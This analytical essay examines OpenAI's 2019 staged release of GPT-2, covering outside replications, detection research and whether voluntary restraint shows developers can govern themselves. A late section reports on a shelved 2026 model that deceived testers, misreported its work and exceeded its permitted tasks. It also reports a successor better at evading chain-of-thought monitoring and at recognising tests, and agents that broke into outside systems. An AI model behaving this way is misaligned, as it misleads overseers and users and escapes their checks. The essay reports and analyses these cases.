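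Nine months after OpenAI published the full model, Fagni and colleagues wrote that fake social media posts, including some by GPT-2, were already in circulation, but that there was "still no misuse episode". This counts against the idea that the delay had been holding back many abusers, and fits better with the model posing little danger or few people wanting to misuse it. However, the researchers had found the accounts behind these posts by searching for mentions of text-generation technology in profiles, web addresses or published code, a method that finds hobbyists and misses anyone trying to deceive. Harrag, Dabbah and colleagues also provide limited evidence about actual misuse. In *Bert Transformer model for Detecting Arabic GPT2 Auto-Generated Tweets*, they describe a detector for Arabic tweets written by GPT-2, which they built to prepare for a possible danger, and do not report a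 malicious campaign.

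## Whether others could copy GPT-2 and what the delay achieved

Withholding GPT-2 could protect people only if those who wanted to misuse it could not easily get a similar model. Many researchers thought the delay stopped nobody, because OpenAI had published its method and a determined group could afford the computing. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. It quotes an assistant professor at New York University who was confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. If these critics were right, OpenAI either misjudged how easily others could copy GPT-2 or wanted something other than protection.

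In February OpenAI had claimed only that withholding the model would limit who copied it first and allow time for discussion. Its staff expected a rival soon. In January 2019 Google researchers had published a post about Transformer-XL, a related design, and listed writing realistic long articles among the design's exciting uses. According to a senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron, he and his colleagues read the post and concluded that other people were about to start talking about such models, and that OpenAI "should try and frame this". The remark fits either motive, because OpenAI would have had to be first both to get publicity and to set an example of caution before a rival published everything in the usual way.

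### What a copy required

OpenAI had published only part of its method in February. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who trained a copy that spring, told Shevlane that OpenAI's code was "basically 80% of what you need". His technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, lists details he had to guess, including how OpenAI had joined separate texts for training and how it had changed the size of its adjustments to the parameters during training. He also used a different procedure for making those adjustments because OpenAI's didn't fit into his hardware's memory.

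The computing was affordable for a company or a government, but much less so for an individual. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, put the cost of training their copy at about $50,000, and Leahy valued the computing he used at about $43,000. The Brown figure covers only one of the ten models the students trained, which together used about $500,000 worth of computing. They published that total, then removed it from their post because they thought it misleading. Their concern was reasonable, since their first model turned out to be the best. Gokaslan also thought that someone willing to wait over a month could train one for under $10,000. But nobody could be sure in advance that a first attempt would work, and Leahy's failed.

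None of the three paid these sums. Google gave them the computing power through TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme for researchers and start-ups. Leahy spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money and about 200 hours. He had almost given up because his hardware was too weak when Google's staff asked him for feedback on the programme and then offered him a far more powerful system. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted research papers that showed off its own AI chips, and that for a while it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on those chips than on NVIDIA's. The critics were right that the cost would not stop a student, but only because Google was willing to cover it.

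Training a copy also costs far more than adapting a model that someone else has published. Shevlane quotes an estimate by Salesforce researchers that it cost $250,000 to train GPT-2, but only $3 to fine-tune BERT, a smaller language model, on a set of reading-comprehension questions. Until someone published the full model's weights, anyone who wanted to fine-tune it on propaganda first had to pay to train a copy or find a sponsor. AVID (2023), a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems, lists the Brown copy as a demonstration that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have made one too. That describes a government or a capable criminal group, but not the people OpenAI had seen discussing misuse on forums, who seemed to understand little about machine learning.

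High training costs protect against copying only temporarily. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) links to instructions for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch at that price.

### Connor Leahy's copy

On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish his version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He believed that a big organisation was hoarding information. He also told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had made copying the model more attractive to him, because it was "much cooler to do something scary".

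Leahy also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and with Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, and mentioned Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy found them friendly and learned from the call, but he still planned to publish.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris said he did not expect GPT-2 itself to do much harm, but that someone would eventually build a dangerous system, and by then researchers would need to be able to delay a release without ridicule or pressure to hurry. This persuaded Leahy at once. He did not want to become known as the first person to break such a norm, and he cancelled his plan six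 days after announcing it.

By then he knew that his copy was poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he gives its perplexity (lower is better) on three benchmarks. The last two columns convert the scores into typical probabilities for the correct next word.

| Benchmark | GPT-2's perplexity | Leahy's copy | GPT-2's typical probability | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 5.4% | 2.3% |
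| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 2.7% | 0.5% |

On LAMBADA, Leahy's copy did worse than the 99 scored by the best system before GPT-2. He judged it no more dangerous than the smallest model OpenAI had published. When he first measured it, he had let training and test texts mix, and he had assumed that similar hardware and code would produce a similar model. But he believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, lead author on the paper about GROVER, the model built to study fake news, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and could probably have succeeded with more data, more money and another month.

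Leahy's decision therefore protected nobody directly, as readers of *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post about the affair on the forum LessWrong, noticed. One of them suggested that, after such an embarrassing result, an essay about responsible restraint was the best way for Leahy to save his reputation. Another replied that if Leahy had mainly wanted the approval of the people he admired at OpenAI, an hour with them should have changed his mind, and it had not. Leahy agreed in a comment that the gesture was symbolic. OpenAI's account of the dangers had not persuaded him, but an argument about precedent did, although it came from someone who thought GPT-2 fairly harmless.

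### The first copy anyone could download

OpenAI called coordination between research groups "difficult, but possible" when it released the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August. It said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a model of the full size. It did not name the groups or say how good their copies were. Leahy's case shows that someone can sincerely claim a replication and be wrong. OpenAI may also have been unaware of other groups. Solaiman and colleagues admit that it was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", because labs usually keep results private until they publish a paper.

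The statement was out of date within two days, because on 22 August Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues publicly released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2*. They reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". Shevlane compared the published scores and judged the copy generally a little worse than the full GPT-2 and better than OpenAI's next-largest version, which had 774 million parameters. These scores measure how well a model predicts text rather than how well it deceives people, but the copy was evidently close to the original.

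Gokaslan and Cohen said they had no earlier experience of language modelling, and concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do what they had done. Their method makes that conclusion less certain. OpenAI had withheld its training code, but they started from GROVER's code, which its developers had published in late May, and found that most of it and most of its settings worked for GPT-2 too. The release of GROVER's code had therefore made GPT-2 much easier to copy by August than it had been in February.

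OpenAI had helped bring this about. Zellers and his colleagues had asked for access to GPT-2, but OpenAI offered them only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld versions. That wasn't enough for their research, so they built GROVER. Gokaslan and Cohen, the Brown students, had also wanted to study GPT-2 and had no access. They sent its authors technical questions several times and got no reply, although they did not tell OpenAI's policy team what they planned. Leahy had announced his plans publicly and received a call the next day. Google's staff encouraged the Brown students to release their model quietly. According to Gokaslan, Google's staff had disliked the attention Leahy's project attracted and did not want a news story about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

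The LessWrong post uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the difficulty OpenAI faced, the unilateralist's curse. When any of several groups can take a step that the others can't undo, the group most willing to take it decides for everyone. Suppose n groups can each publish a copy, and each does so with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

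1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each group independently has a 10% chance of publishing its model, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five groups and 88% with twenty. OpenAI could limit the number of groups by withholding its training code, more or less as it had claimed in February, and could make each group less likely to publish by talking to people such as Leahy. But the groups' choices were not independent. After others had published, GROVER's developers decided there was little harm in releasing their own largest model, and did so in September.

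### Larger models and the "test case"

The table shows what outsiders could download from other developers before OpenAI published the full GPT-2. It is based on Shevlane and the developers' own accounts, and OpenAI's timeline also gives NVIDIA's date.

| Date (2019) | Developer | Largest model | What others could download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | GROVER's team | About the size of the full GPT-2 | Training code, smaller text generators, detectors of every size |
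| June | Leahy | 1.5 billion parameters | Code, and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's May release |
| August | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | Training code |
| 22 August | Gokaslan and Cohen | 1.5 billion | The full model |
| September | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | The full model |
| September | GROVER's team | As in May | The full model |

NVIDIA's model, Megatron, was more than five times as large as GPT-2. NVIDIA withheld the weights but published the code, which helped its customers train such models on its chips. Cameron told Shevlane that the company withheld the weights to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. Salesforce's CTRL was probably more useful than GPT-2 to a propagandist, because a user could tell it what kind of text to write, such as posts in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory page. Salesforce asked users to avoid various harms but acknowledged that the request had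 no legal force.

In November OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule despite these models to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". This is a large concession, because for the last 75 days of the delay anyone could download a model about as capable as GPT-2, so keeping the original back prevented very little. Solaiman and colleagues go further, writing that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller model, and motivated people could replicate the rest. But OpenAI had done both on 14 February, so by that reasoning withholding the full model had never offered much protection against motivated people with resources.

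OpenAI's public explanation also omits that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release, as Cameron admitted to Shevlane. The schedule was apparently less fixed than the phrase "original staged release plan" implies, though other people's models and a wish to complete the example of a staged release could both have influenced the date.

OpenAI meant the delay partly as an example from the beginning, and did not invent that purpose in November to excuse a delay that had failed. Cameron said that staff had wanted to withhold GPT-2 because they feared misuse, but that it was "also a symbolic thing". They thought that if publication norms did not start to change while the models were weak, nobody would be ready to change them five years later, when it would matter more. By autumn, setting an example had become the main reason for the delay.

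That limits how much of the nine months can count as restraint. Fear of what people would do with GPT-2 could explain the delay until late August. After that, releasing the model would have added little harm, and OpenAI gave up little by withholding it, since users who wanted a large model had others to choose from. OpenAI may have finished the demonstration out of public spirit, but it was not making a sacrifice to keep a dangerous tool away from people.

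### Whether withholding slowed work on detection

A week after publishing his copy of GPT-2, Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the original slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying the text they generated.

Zellers's experience supports him. OpenAI offered his team a version of GPT-2 that picked each word from a short list of the most likely ones, which makes text unnaturally predictable and easy for software to recognise. Zellers wanted to test a method that was harder to detect, as a forger would use, but OpenAI's demonstration did not let him change the setting. Solaiman and colleagues also describe experiments at Facebook in which detectors worked well on models similar to the one they had learned from, but much less well on models trained on different data. A researcher without access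 to GPT-2 therefore risked building a detector that worked poorly on it.

Work on detection, however, depended less on having the model once OpenAI had published sample outputs in May. GROVER's team needed only from April to late May to train its models and detectors. Judging by these dates, withholding GPT-2 delayed work on detection by about three months, while the first public copy appeared after six months. Cohen's comparison looks doubtful, though his complaint about access was fair.

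It also matters how much a better detector would have helped. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe studied the general question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Whether publication favours attackers or defenders depends, among other things, on whether an adequate defence is possible and on whether the knowledge would emerge outside the research community anyway. A simplified version of this reasoning fits in one line. Let A be the harm that attackers could do with the published model, q the chance that they would have had an equivalent without it, and D the harm that defenders could prevent only because of publication. Then publishing reduces harm on balance if

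D > (1 − q) × A.

The argument from easy copying amounts to a claim that attackers would almost certainly have obtained a similar model anyway, and Cohen's objection amounts to a claim that publication would have greatly helped defenders. Both are often true of flaws in ordinary software, since attackers search for the same flaws and a patch protects everyone who installs it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers had borrowed their conclusions about publication from computer security, and that they cannot assume publication favours defenders in AI.

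GPT-2 doesn't fit the software pattern well. A detector protects readers only if websites run it, and in his thesis Shevlane asks whether they would pay to check everything people post and whether users would accept it. He asked Zellers why releasing a text generator along with its detector should make the world safer, when handing out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make it more dangerous. Zellers agreed that he would not give everyone a machine gun, but said that researchers should be able to take the guns apart to look for defences. This is an argument for giving researchers access, and OpenAI could have given more researchers access without publishing anything. Its reason for caution was that every additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely. Zellers had accepted that risk with GROVER. He sent its largest version to researchers who emailed him, after looking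 up their names on Google.

The chance that an attacker could get a comparable model without OpenAI's release, q, also depended on the attacker. In February it was high for a government and low for an amateur, so publication would mainly have helped amateurs. By the end of September it was close to 1 for anyone with an internet connection, so even a weak detector was reason enough to publish.

### What the delay was worth

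OpenAI withheld the full model for 264 days, and the first public copy appeared after 189. Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a similar model, and calls the staged release "a partial success". His lower figure presumably allows for GROVER, another such model, which was never very securely guarded.

The delay most affected people who could use a model but could not train one. Through its monitoring, OpenAI found that such people discussed misuse but did almost nothing to carry it out, so the delay probably prevented little harm. It still had some value as a precaution against the least capable attackers, but not against governments.

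OpenAI also wanted and needed the time for research. Cameron recalled that in April a colleague "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out that they were far from knowing enough to make good decisions. Most of what OpenAI learned about readers and extremists came after that conversation. Solaiman and colleagues also hoped the delay would give the public time to become more sceptical of what it reads, but whether it did is much harder to check.

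Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, one of the institutions behind GROVER, praised the gradual process but doubted that it had needed "all the fanfare". The discussion OpenAI wanted started quickly. In early March, less than a month after the announcement, researchers and managers at a dinner OpenAI organised with the Partnership on AI debated whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. They did not agree, though one guest with a leading role at a major lab left keen to look into adding such a check to its review process. The decision to withhold GPT-2 prompted this debate, which would have happened even if OpenAI had published the full model that spring.

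## What OpenAI's later conduct says about its motives in 2019

Seven months after it published the full GPT-2, OpenAI had a product to sell and did not release the model behind it. Since OpenAI closed its models once it could make money by doing so, one could infer that its caution over GPT-2 was probably self-serving too.

This inference depends on the premises that OpenAI stopped publishing weights to make money, not because it feared misuse, and that the people who withheld GPT-2 already had the later company's motives. Both are open to doubt, and OpenAI's record after 2019 is less uniform than the inference assumes.

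| Date | Model | What outsiders got | OpenAI's commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | GPT-2 | Full weights | No product, but $1 billion from Microsoft in July |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Access through a commercial service | Its first product |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | Full weights of two models | It sold stronger models and kept their weights private |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing | It had the previous version to sell |

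### GPT-3 and the Microsoft licence

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI did not publish its weights. From June 2020, developers could use the model through an API, which let their programs send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product, and by September the company had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

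OpenAI gave three reasons in June for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The model was too large and expensive for most people to run, so an API would let smaller businesses use it. And OpenAI could respond if someone misused the API, whereas it could not take back published weights.

The first reason is openly commercial. The second is true but doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the weights. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and GPT-2 about 3, so a hobbyist could run GPT-2 at home but not GPT-3. But universities and cloud companies could have run GPT-3, and OpenAI could have both published the weights and sold an API. The third reason is the same worry about misuse that OpenAI gave in 2019. It had become more persuasive because OpenAI now had a way to let people use a model while monitoring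 what they did with it.

Watching how customers used the API proved useful to OpenAI. After two years of running it, OpenAI wrote that misuse often came in "different forms than we feared most", which it could hardly have learned without customers. The finding also suggests that some of its fears had been misplaced.

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products. It described this as a way to democratise AI, which is an odd description of an exclusive deal. Other customers could still send text to the model through the API. Fear of misuse explains the API much better than it explains the licence. If OpenAI wanted only to keep GPT-3 away from spammers and propagandists, it could have licensed the model to other large, careful companies, or to universities under the kind of agreement it had drawn up for GPT-2. The simpler explanation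 is that exclusivity is something an investor pays for, although it's also true that every extra holder makes a leak more likely.

So the first premise is partly right. Money explains the exclusive licence, and OpenAI gave it as one reason for the API. But fear of misuse and the wish for revenue were both reasons to keep GPT-3's weights private, so the decision doesn't show which OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted. The decision also fails the loss condition for restraint against interest, since OpenAI gained a business by withholding the model. It therefore can't prove restraint, but it also doesn't show that OpenAI's stated fears were false, in 2020 or earlier.

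### The model OpenAI gave away

The inference also has to accommodate the fact that OpenAI did publish the full GPT-2, after Microsoft had invested in the company.

OpenAI's decision to release the model nine months later is evidence against the charge that safety was an excuse to stop publishing, but it hardly weakens the charge that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for headlines. OpenAI had already received that coverage in February, and releasing the model could not undo it. A lab seeking attention might even have welcomed a second round of coverage.

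OpenAI also gave up little by releasing the model. Anyone could already download one of similar quality by then, and OpenAI's next model would be far stronger. It would help to know whether its staff were already planning the API in November 2019, because that would show whether they expected to make GPT-2 obsolete or were giving away the best thing they had.

### The open models of 2025

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 5 August 2025, when it released two under the name gpt-oss. It had planned to release them in July, but on 11 July Sam Altman announced that the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that nobody can recall weights once they are out, a reason that had applied equally to GPT-2.

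In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published that March, OpenAI had already written that anyone sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious person might alter them, "including by finetuning". Before the release of gpt-oss, Eric Wallace and other OpenAI researchers tested this by finetuning the larger of the two models, trying to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which contestants break into practice systems.

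They then compared the altered model with others. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a model OpenAI sold but did not publish, and o3 was below the level that the company's safety rules class as "High" in both fields. The altered gpt-oss was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than models that others had already published. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

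In February 2019 OpenAI had announced no level of danger above which it would refuse to publish a model, and it had only begun to test models by adapting them to bad purposes. It had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews, an experiment it later listed among the "proofs of concept" it weighed before the May release. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing after OpenAI had decided to withhold it, whereas Wallace and his colleagues tested the 2025 model before OpenAI decided to release it. OpenAI could also compare the 2025 model with many published rivals, while no one had published a model comparable to GPT-2 in February 2019.

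By comparison, the 2019 decision looks reasonable but badly prepared. Withholding GPT-2 was sensible when OpenAI didn't know how risky release would be, and by 2025 it had found a way to learn more about the risks before deciding. The 2025 method also has limits. OpenAI set the threshold and ran and graded the tests itself, although outside experts reviewed the method. The tests covered biology and hacking, so they reveal little about the misuse OpenAI feared in 2019, such as fake news, impersonation and abuse.

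The release of gpt-oss is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because by 2025 openness could also serve its commercial interests. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published a strong model, R1, in January of that year, and Altman wrote soon afterwards that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. OpenAI had customers it could lose to free alternatives. It also released GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed, two days after gpt-oss, so few of its paying users would have chosen gpt-oss instead. The delay for testing lasted about three weeks. The release refutes the crude cynical view that OpenAI keeps all its models closed and cites safety as the reason, but it is consistent with the more careful view that OpenAI opens and closes its models as its interests require.

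### The 2025 dispute over the history

In a March 2025 post, OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its earlier "discontinuous" view that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. By then it believed in a "continuous world", in which each system is somewhat more useful than the last. In that world, it held, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it, which it calls iterative deployment.

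OpenAI seems to have revised the wording of this passage. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. In another version, the caution was "outsized" and OpenAI "initially didn't release" the model. If Mowshowitz quoted the earlier version, someone at OpenAI noticed that it left out the eventual release.

Miles Brundage, who took part in the 2019 discussions and had since left the company, rejected the explanation. According to Nolan, he wrote that GPT-2's release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, and that no part of the release had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

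The 2019 documents mostly support him on the second point. In the February post, OpenAI described GPT-2 as perhaps "the early beginnings" of safety concerns "which we expect may grow over time", and it asked governments to measure the progress of AI capabilities. Someone who expected one sudden leap would have less use for such measurements. In May, OpenAI said it was releasing the model in stages so that people could assess each version and study its effects before the next. That approach suits what OpenAI would later call a continuous world.

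There is some evidence on the other side. In his 2016 email about openness, Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the February post, had considered the possibility that AI would improve suddenly. Jack Clark and the employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron both described the decision partly as preparation for more powerful systems. So staff did treat GPT-2 as practice. But in 2025, OpenAI wrongly assumed that only people who expect a sudden leap would practise this way. A lab that expects each model to be somewhat more dangerous than the last has just as good a reason to practise on a weak one, and perhaps a better one, since it will get to use what it learned.

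"Outsized" is also a judgement made with hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI did not say that it was being more careful than the model warranted.

Brundage's first claim is too strong. The release looks like iterative deployment from May onwards, but in February OpenAI announced no further stages. The release also differed in principle, because iterative deployment means learning about a system's dangers by letting people use it, usually through a service that the company can change or switch off. OpenAI wanted to learn about the dangers of the full GPT-2 before releasing it, from smaller models and from partners under contract, because it could not take the model back afterwards.

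Brundage added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time, but Nolan's quotation doesn't name them. The February post shows that OpenAI had asked outsiders to comment on drafts, among them the law professors Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof, the governance researcher Allan Dafoe, and Sam Bowman, who worked on language processing at New York University. This counts against the impression that OpenAI spoke only to journalists, although commenting on a draft is not the same as testing the model.

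Both sides had a stake in this dispute. Brundage was defending his own work. OpenAI in 2025 released products often, and it benefited from an account of its history in which withholding a model reflected an outdated theory. Brundage saw this, and much of his complaint was about the future. He thought OpenAI was setting up "a burden of proof" under which people who raise concerns must show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, or the company will keep shipping. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that gradual release works best when each version differs only slightly from the one before, and that he was not convinced this would be true of OpenAI's systems. GPT-3 had already been a large change from GPT-2, at more than 100 times its size.

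OpenAI and Brundage did agree that the people who withheld GPT-2 were afraid of what others might do with it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the company, still accused it of hype, telling Nolan that the 2025 post was "a way to hype AGI". Critics in 2019 had made the same accusation when OpenAI withheld a model, whereas Marcus made it when the company explained why it would no longer be so cautious. They may both be right, but if the accusation fits both caution and a move away from it, neither behaviour can confirm it.

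The 2025 theory didn't last long either. In a later post on OpenAI's website, the writer expects the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and calls for "extreme caution". A series of jumps differs somewhat from the single leap of the discontinuous view, but it is also far from steady, manageable growth. This suggests that the 2025 post is better evidence of what OpenAI believed in 2025 than in 2019.

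### The model OpenAI shelved in 2026

The closest later parallel to GPT-2 came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade of its most advanced model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool, where it was meant to carry out complicated tasks with little human help.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises the reasons OpenAI discussed with the Wall Street Journal. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds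 that the model tried to use outside tools even where this could create safety risks. One improvement was that it gave up less readily when a task became hard.

The decision fairly clearly meets the first two conditions for restraint. OpenAI had the model and had planned to release it, and it had solid grounds for thinking that release could hurt other people. It had only imagined the misuse of GPT-2, but by September 2026 its own experimental agents had broken into Hugging Face, and one of its models had accessed an Australian health database.

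OpenAI intended to release GPT-6.1 before it saw the test results, so the results probably changed its decision. There is no such evidence for GPT-2, because no one has produced an earlier plan to publish it. But OpenAI's motive for holding GPT-6.1 back is still unclear, because a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A customer who asks an agent to fix a program wants to know whether it did, so OpenAI might have delayed the release for commercial reasons alone.

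The loss was real, at least in part, because this time OpenAI had something to sell. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out that the news came on the eve of the company's developer conference and on the same day that its rival Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to offer customers, and it planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. Releasing GPT-6.1 would also have been risky. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. A release that went wrong that week could have done OpenAI serious damage. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI expected to be worse off on balance, though it had much more at stake than in 2019.

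The publicity charge fits the 2026 case poorly. In 2019 OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2 implied that the model was good, because its text would be dangerous in the way OpenAI described only if it could fool people. In 2026 the reason was a defect in its agent, which exceeded its instructions and was less than honest about it. Few companies would announce such a defect to attract business customers. OpenAI may have wanted publicity to look responsible while regulators were watching, and its head of safety systems did discuss the decision with a national newspaper. But that motive would be more defensive than the one critics alleged over GPT-2.

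OpenAI kept updating its other models in the meantime. On 7 October it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on new versions of two of them, with sections on whether the models obey restrictions and avoid deceiving users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from listing its shares.

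OpenAI's disclosures about the new model make the earlier decision harder to interpret. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to "omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. Jain's complaint about GPT-6.1 had partly concerned how it reported its work. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI checks for signs of misbehaviour. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Mowshowitz considered merely matching the old scores a setback.

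OpenAI may have fixed the worst of what it found in GPT-6.1, and it said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. But these results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on that model. An outsider also can't rule out that the standard that GPT-6.1 failed in September had become easier to meet by November. Either way, the delay lasted about seven weeks at most, and a company's willingness to accept that for safety doesn't show that it would accept a delay of a year.

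### Different people and different incentives

Even if the least favourable reading of this conduct is right and OpenAI now acts from self-interest, that would not by itself show that it did so in February 2019, because at least five of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement have left. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark went to Anthropic, and Sutskever and Brundage left later. OpenAI, which has since shelved GPT-6.1, still has some of the same leaders, but it has lost most of the people who wrote down its reasons for withholding GPT-2.

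The departures explain less about the decision to keep GPT-3 private, because Anthropic's founders left at the end of 2020, after OpenAI had launched the API and licensed the model to Microsoft. Much the same group was therefore at the company for both decisions, about 16 months apart, so GPT-3 is probably better evidence of the motives of 2019 than anything OpenAI has done since. But the company's situation had changed by 2020. It had an investor that expected something in return, a model that cost much more to run, and a product through which it could earn money and watch for abuse. The same people could have published GPT-2 and kept GPT-3 private without any change in their values.

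A little algebra separates the two weaknesses. Let a be the chance that a self-serving company would do what OpenAI later did, and b the chance that a company worried about misuse would do it. Let r be the chance that the company's motives have carried over from 2019. If they have not, assume that either motive is equally likely. A reader who starts out evenly divided about 2019 should then put the probability that OpenAI was self-serving at

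1/2 + r × (a − b) / (2 × (a + b)).

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that OpenAI was self-serving in 2019. If a self-serving company would have kept GPT-3 closed 95% of the time and a worried one 80% of the time, OpenAI's decision to keep it closed raises that belief to only 54%, even if its motives never changed, because both kinds of company would usually have done the same thing. A later act that a self-serving company would have taken 90% of the time and a worried one 30% of the time would raise it to 75% if motives never changed, but to only 62.5% if there was an even chance that they had carried over. These percentages are guesses, but they show why neither kind of evidence should change the reader's view much.

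The formula also assumes that people leave for reasons unconnected with caution, but several former employees have said otherwise. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on the long-term risks of AI with Sutskever, said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Nolan. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, estimated in 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once worked on such risks had left. If the most cautious people left because the company was becoming less cautious, its later conduct makes the OpenAI of 2019 look more self-interested than it was. Former employees have their own reasons for telling the story this way, especially those who joined a competitor.

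Three of the seven signatories went to Anthropic, but its conduct is no clearer evidence of their motives than OpenAI's. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. But like OpenAI, it sells access to its models and keeps their weights private, so keeping a model closed is also good for its business.

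## What the episode shows about developers governing themselves

Someone can cite GPT-2 as a success for self-governance without knowing exactly why OpenAI withheld it. Self-governance means that a developer sets and applies limits on its own conduct, and no outside body can compel it. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, yet it did, which might suggest that governments can leave such decisions to the companies. Set out in steps, the argument is:

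1. OpenAI held GPT-2 back voluntarily.
2. Holding it back cost OpenAI something.
3. Other developers would do the same when the stakes were higher.
4. The public can therefore rely on developers to govern themselves.

### How far one case supports the argument

OpenAI clearly withheld GPT-2 voluntarily. It lost something by doing so but may have gained more, so at most the case shows a developer accepting a small loss.

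The step from OpenAI to other developers is a prediction, and higher stakes make it less certain. A more capable model can do more harm, which is a reason to withhold it, but it can usually also earn more money, which is a reason to release it. As before, a developer withholds a model if its gain from withholding (g) and the value it places on the harm prevented (h) together exceed its loss (c). Say that for a model like GPT-2 these are 2, 1 and 2.5 in some common unit. The developer withholds the model, because 3 is more than 2.5. Now imagine a later model that is ten times as dangerous and ten times as valuable, while the headlines are worth the same as before. The comparison becomes

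2 + 10 = 12 < 25,

and the same developer, with the same values, releases it. If the developer had cared three times as much about the harm, the left side would be 2 + 30 = 32 and it would withhold the later model too. In 2019 both developers would have behaved identically, so GPT-2 can't tell us which of them OpenAI was.

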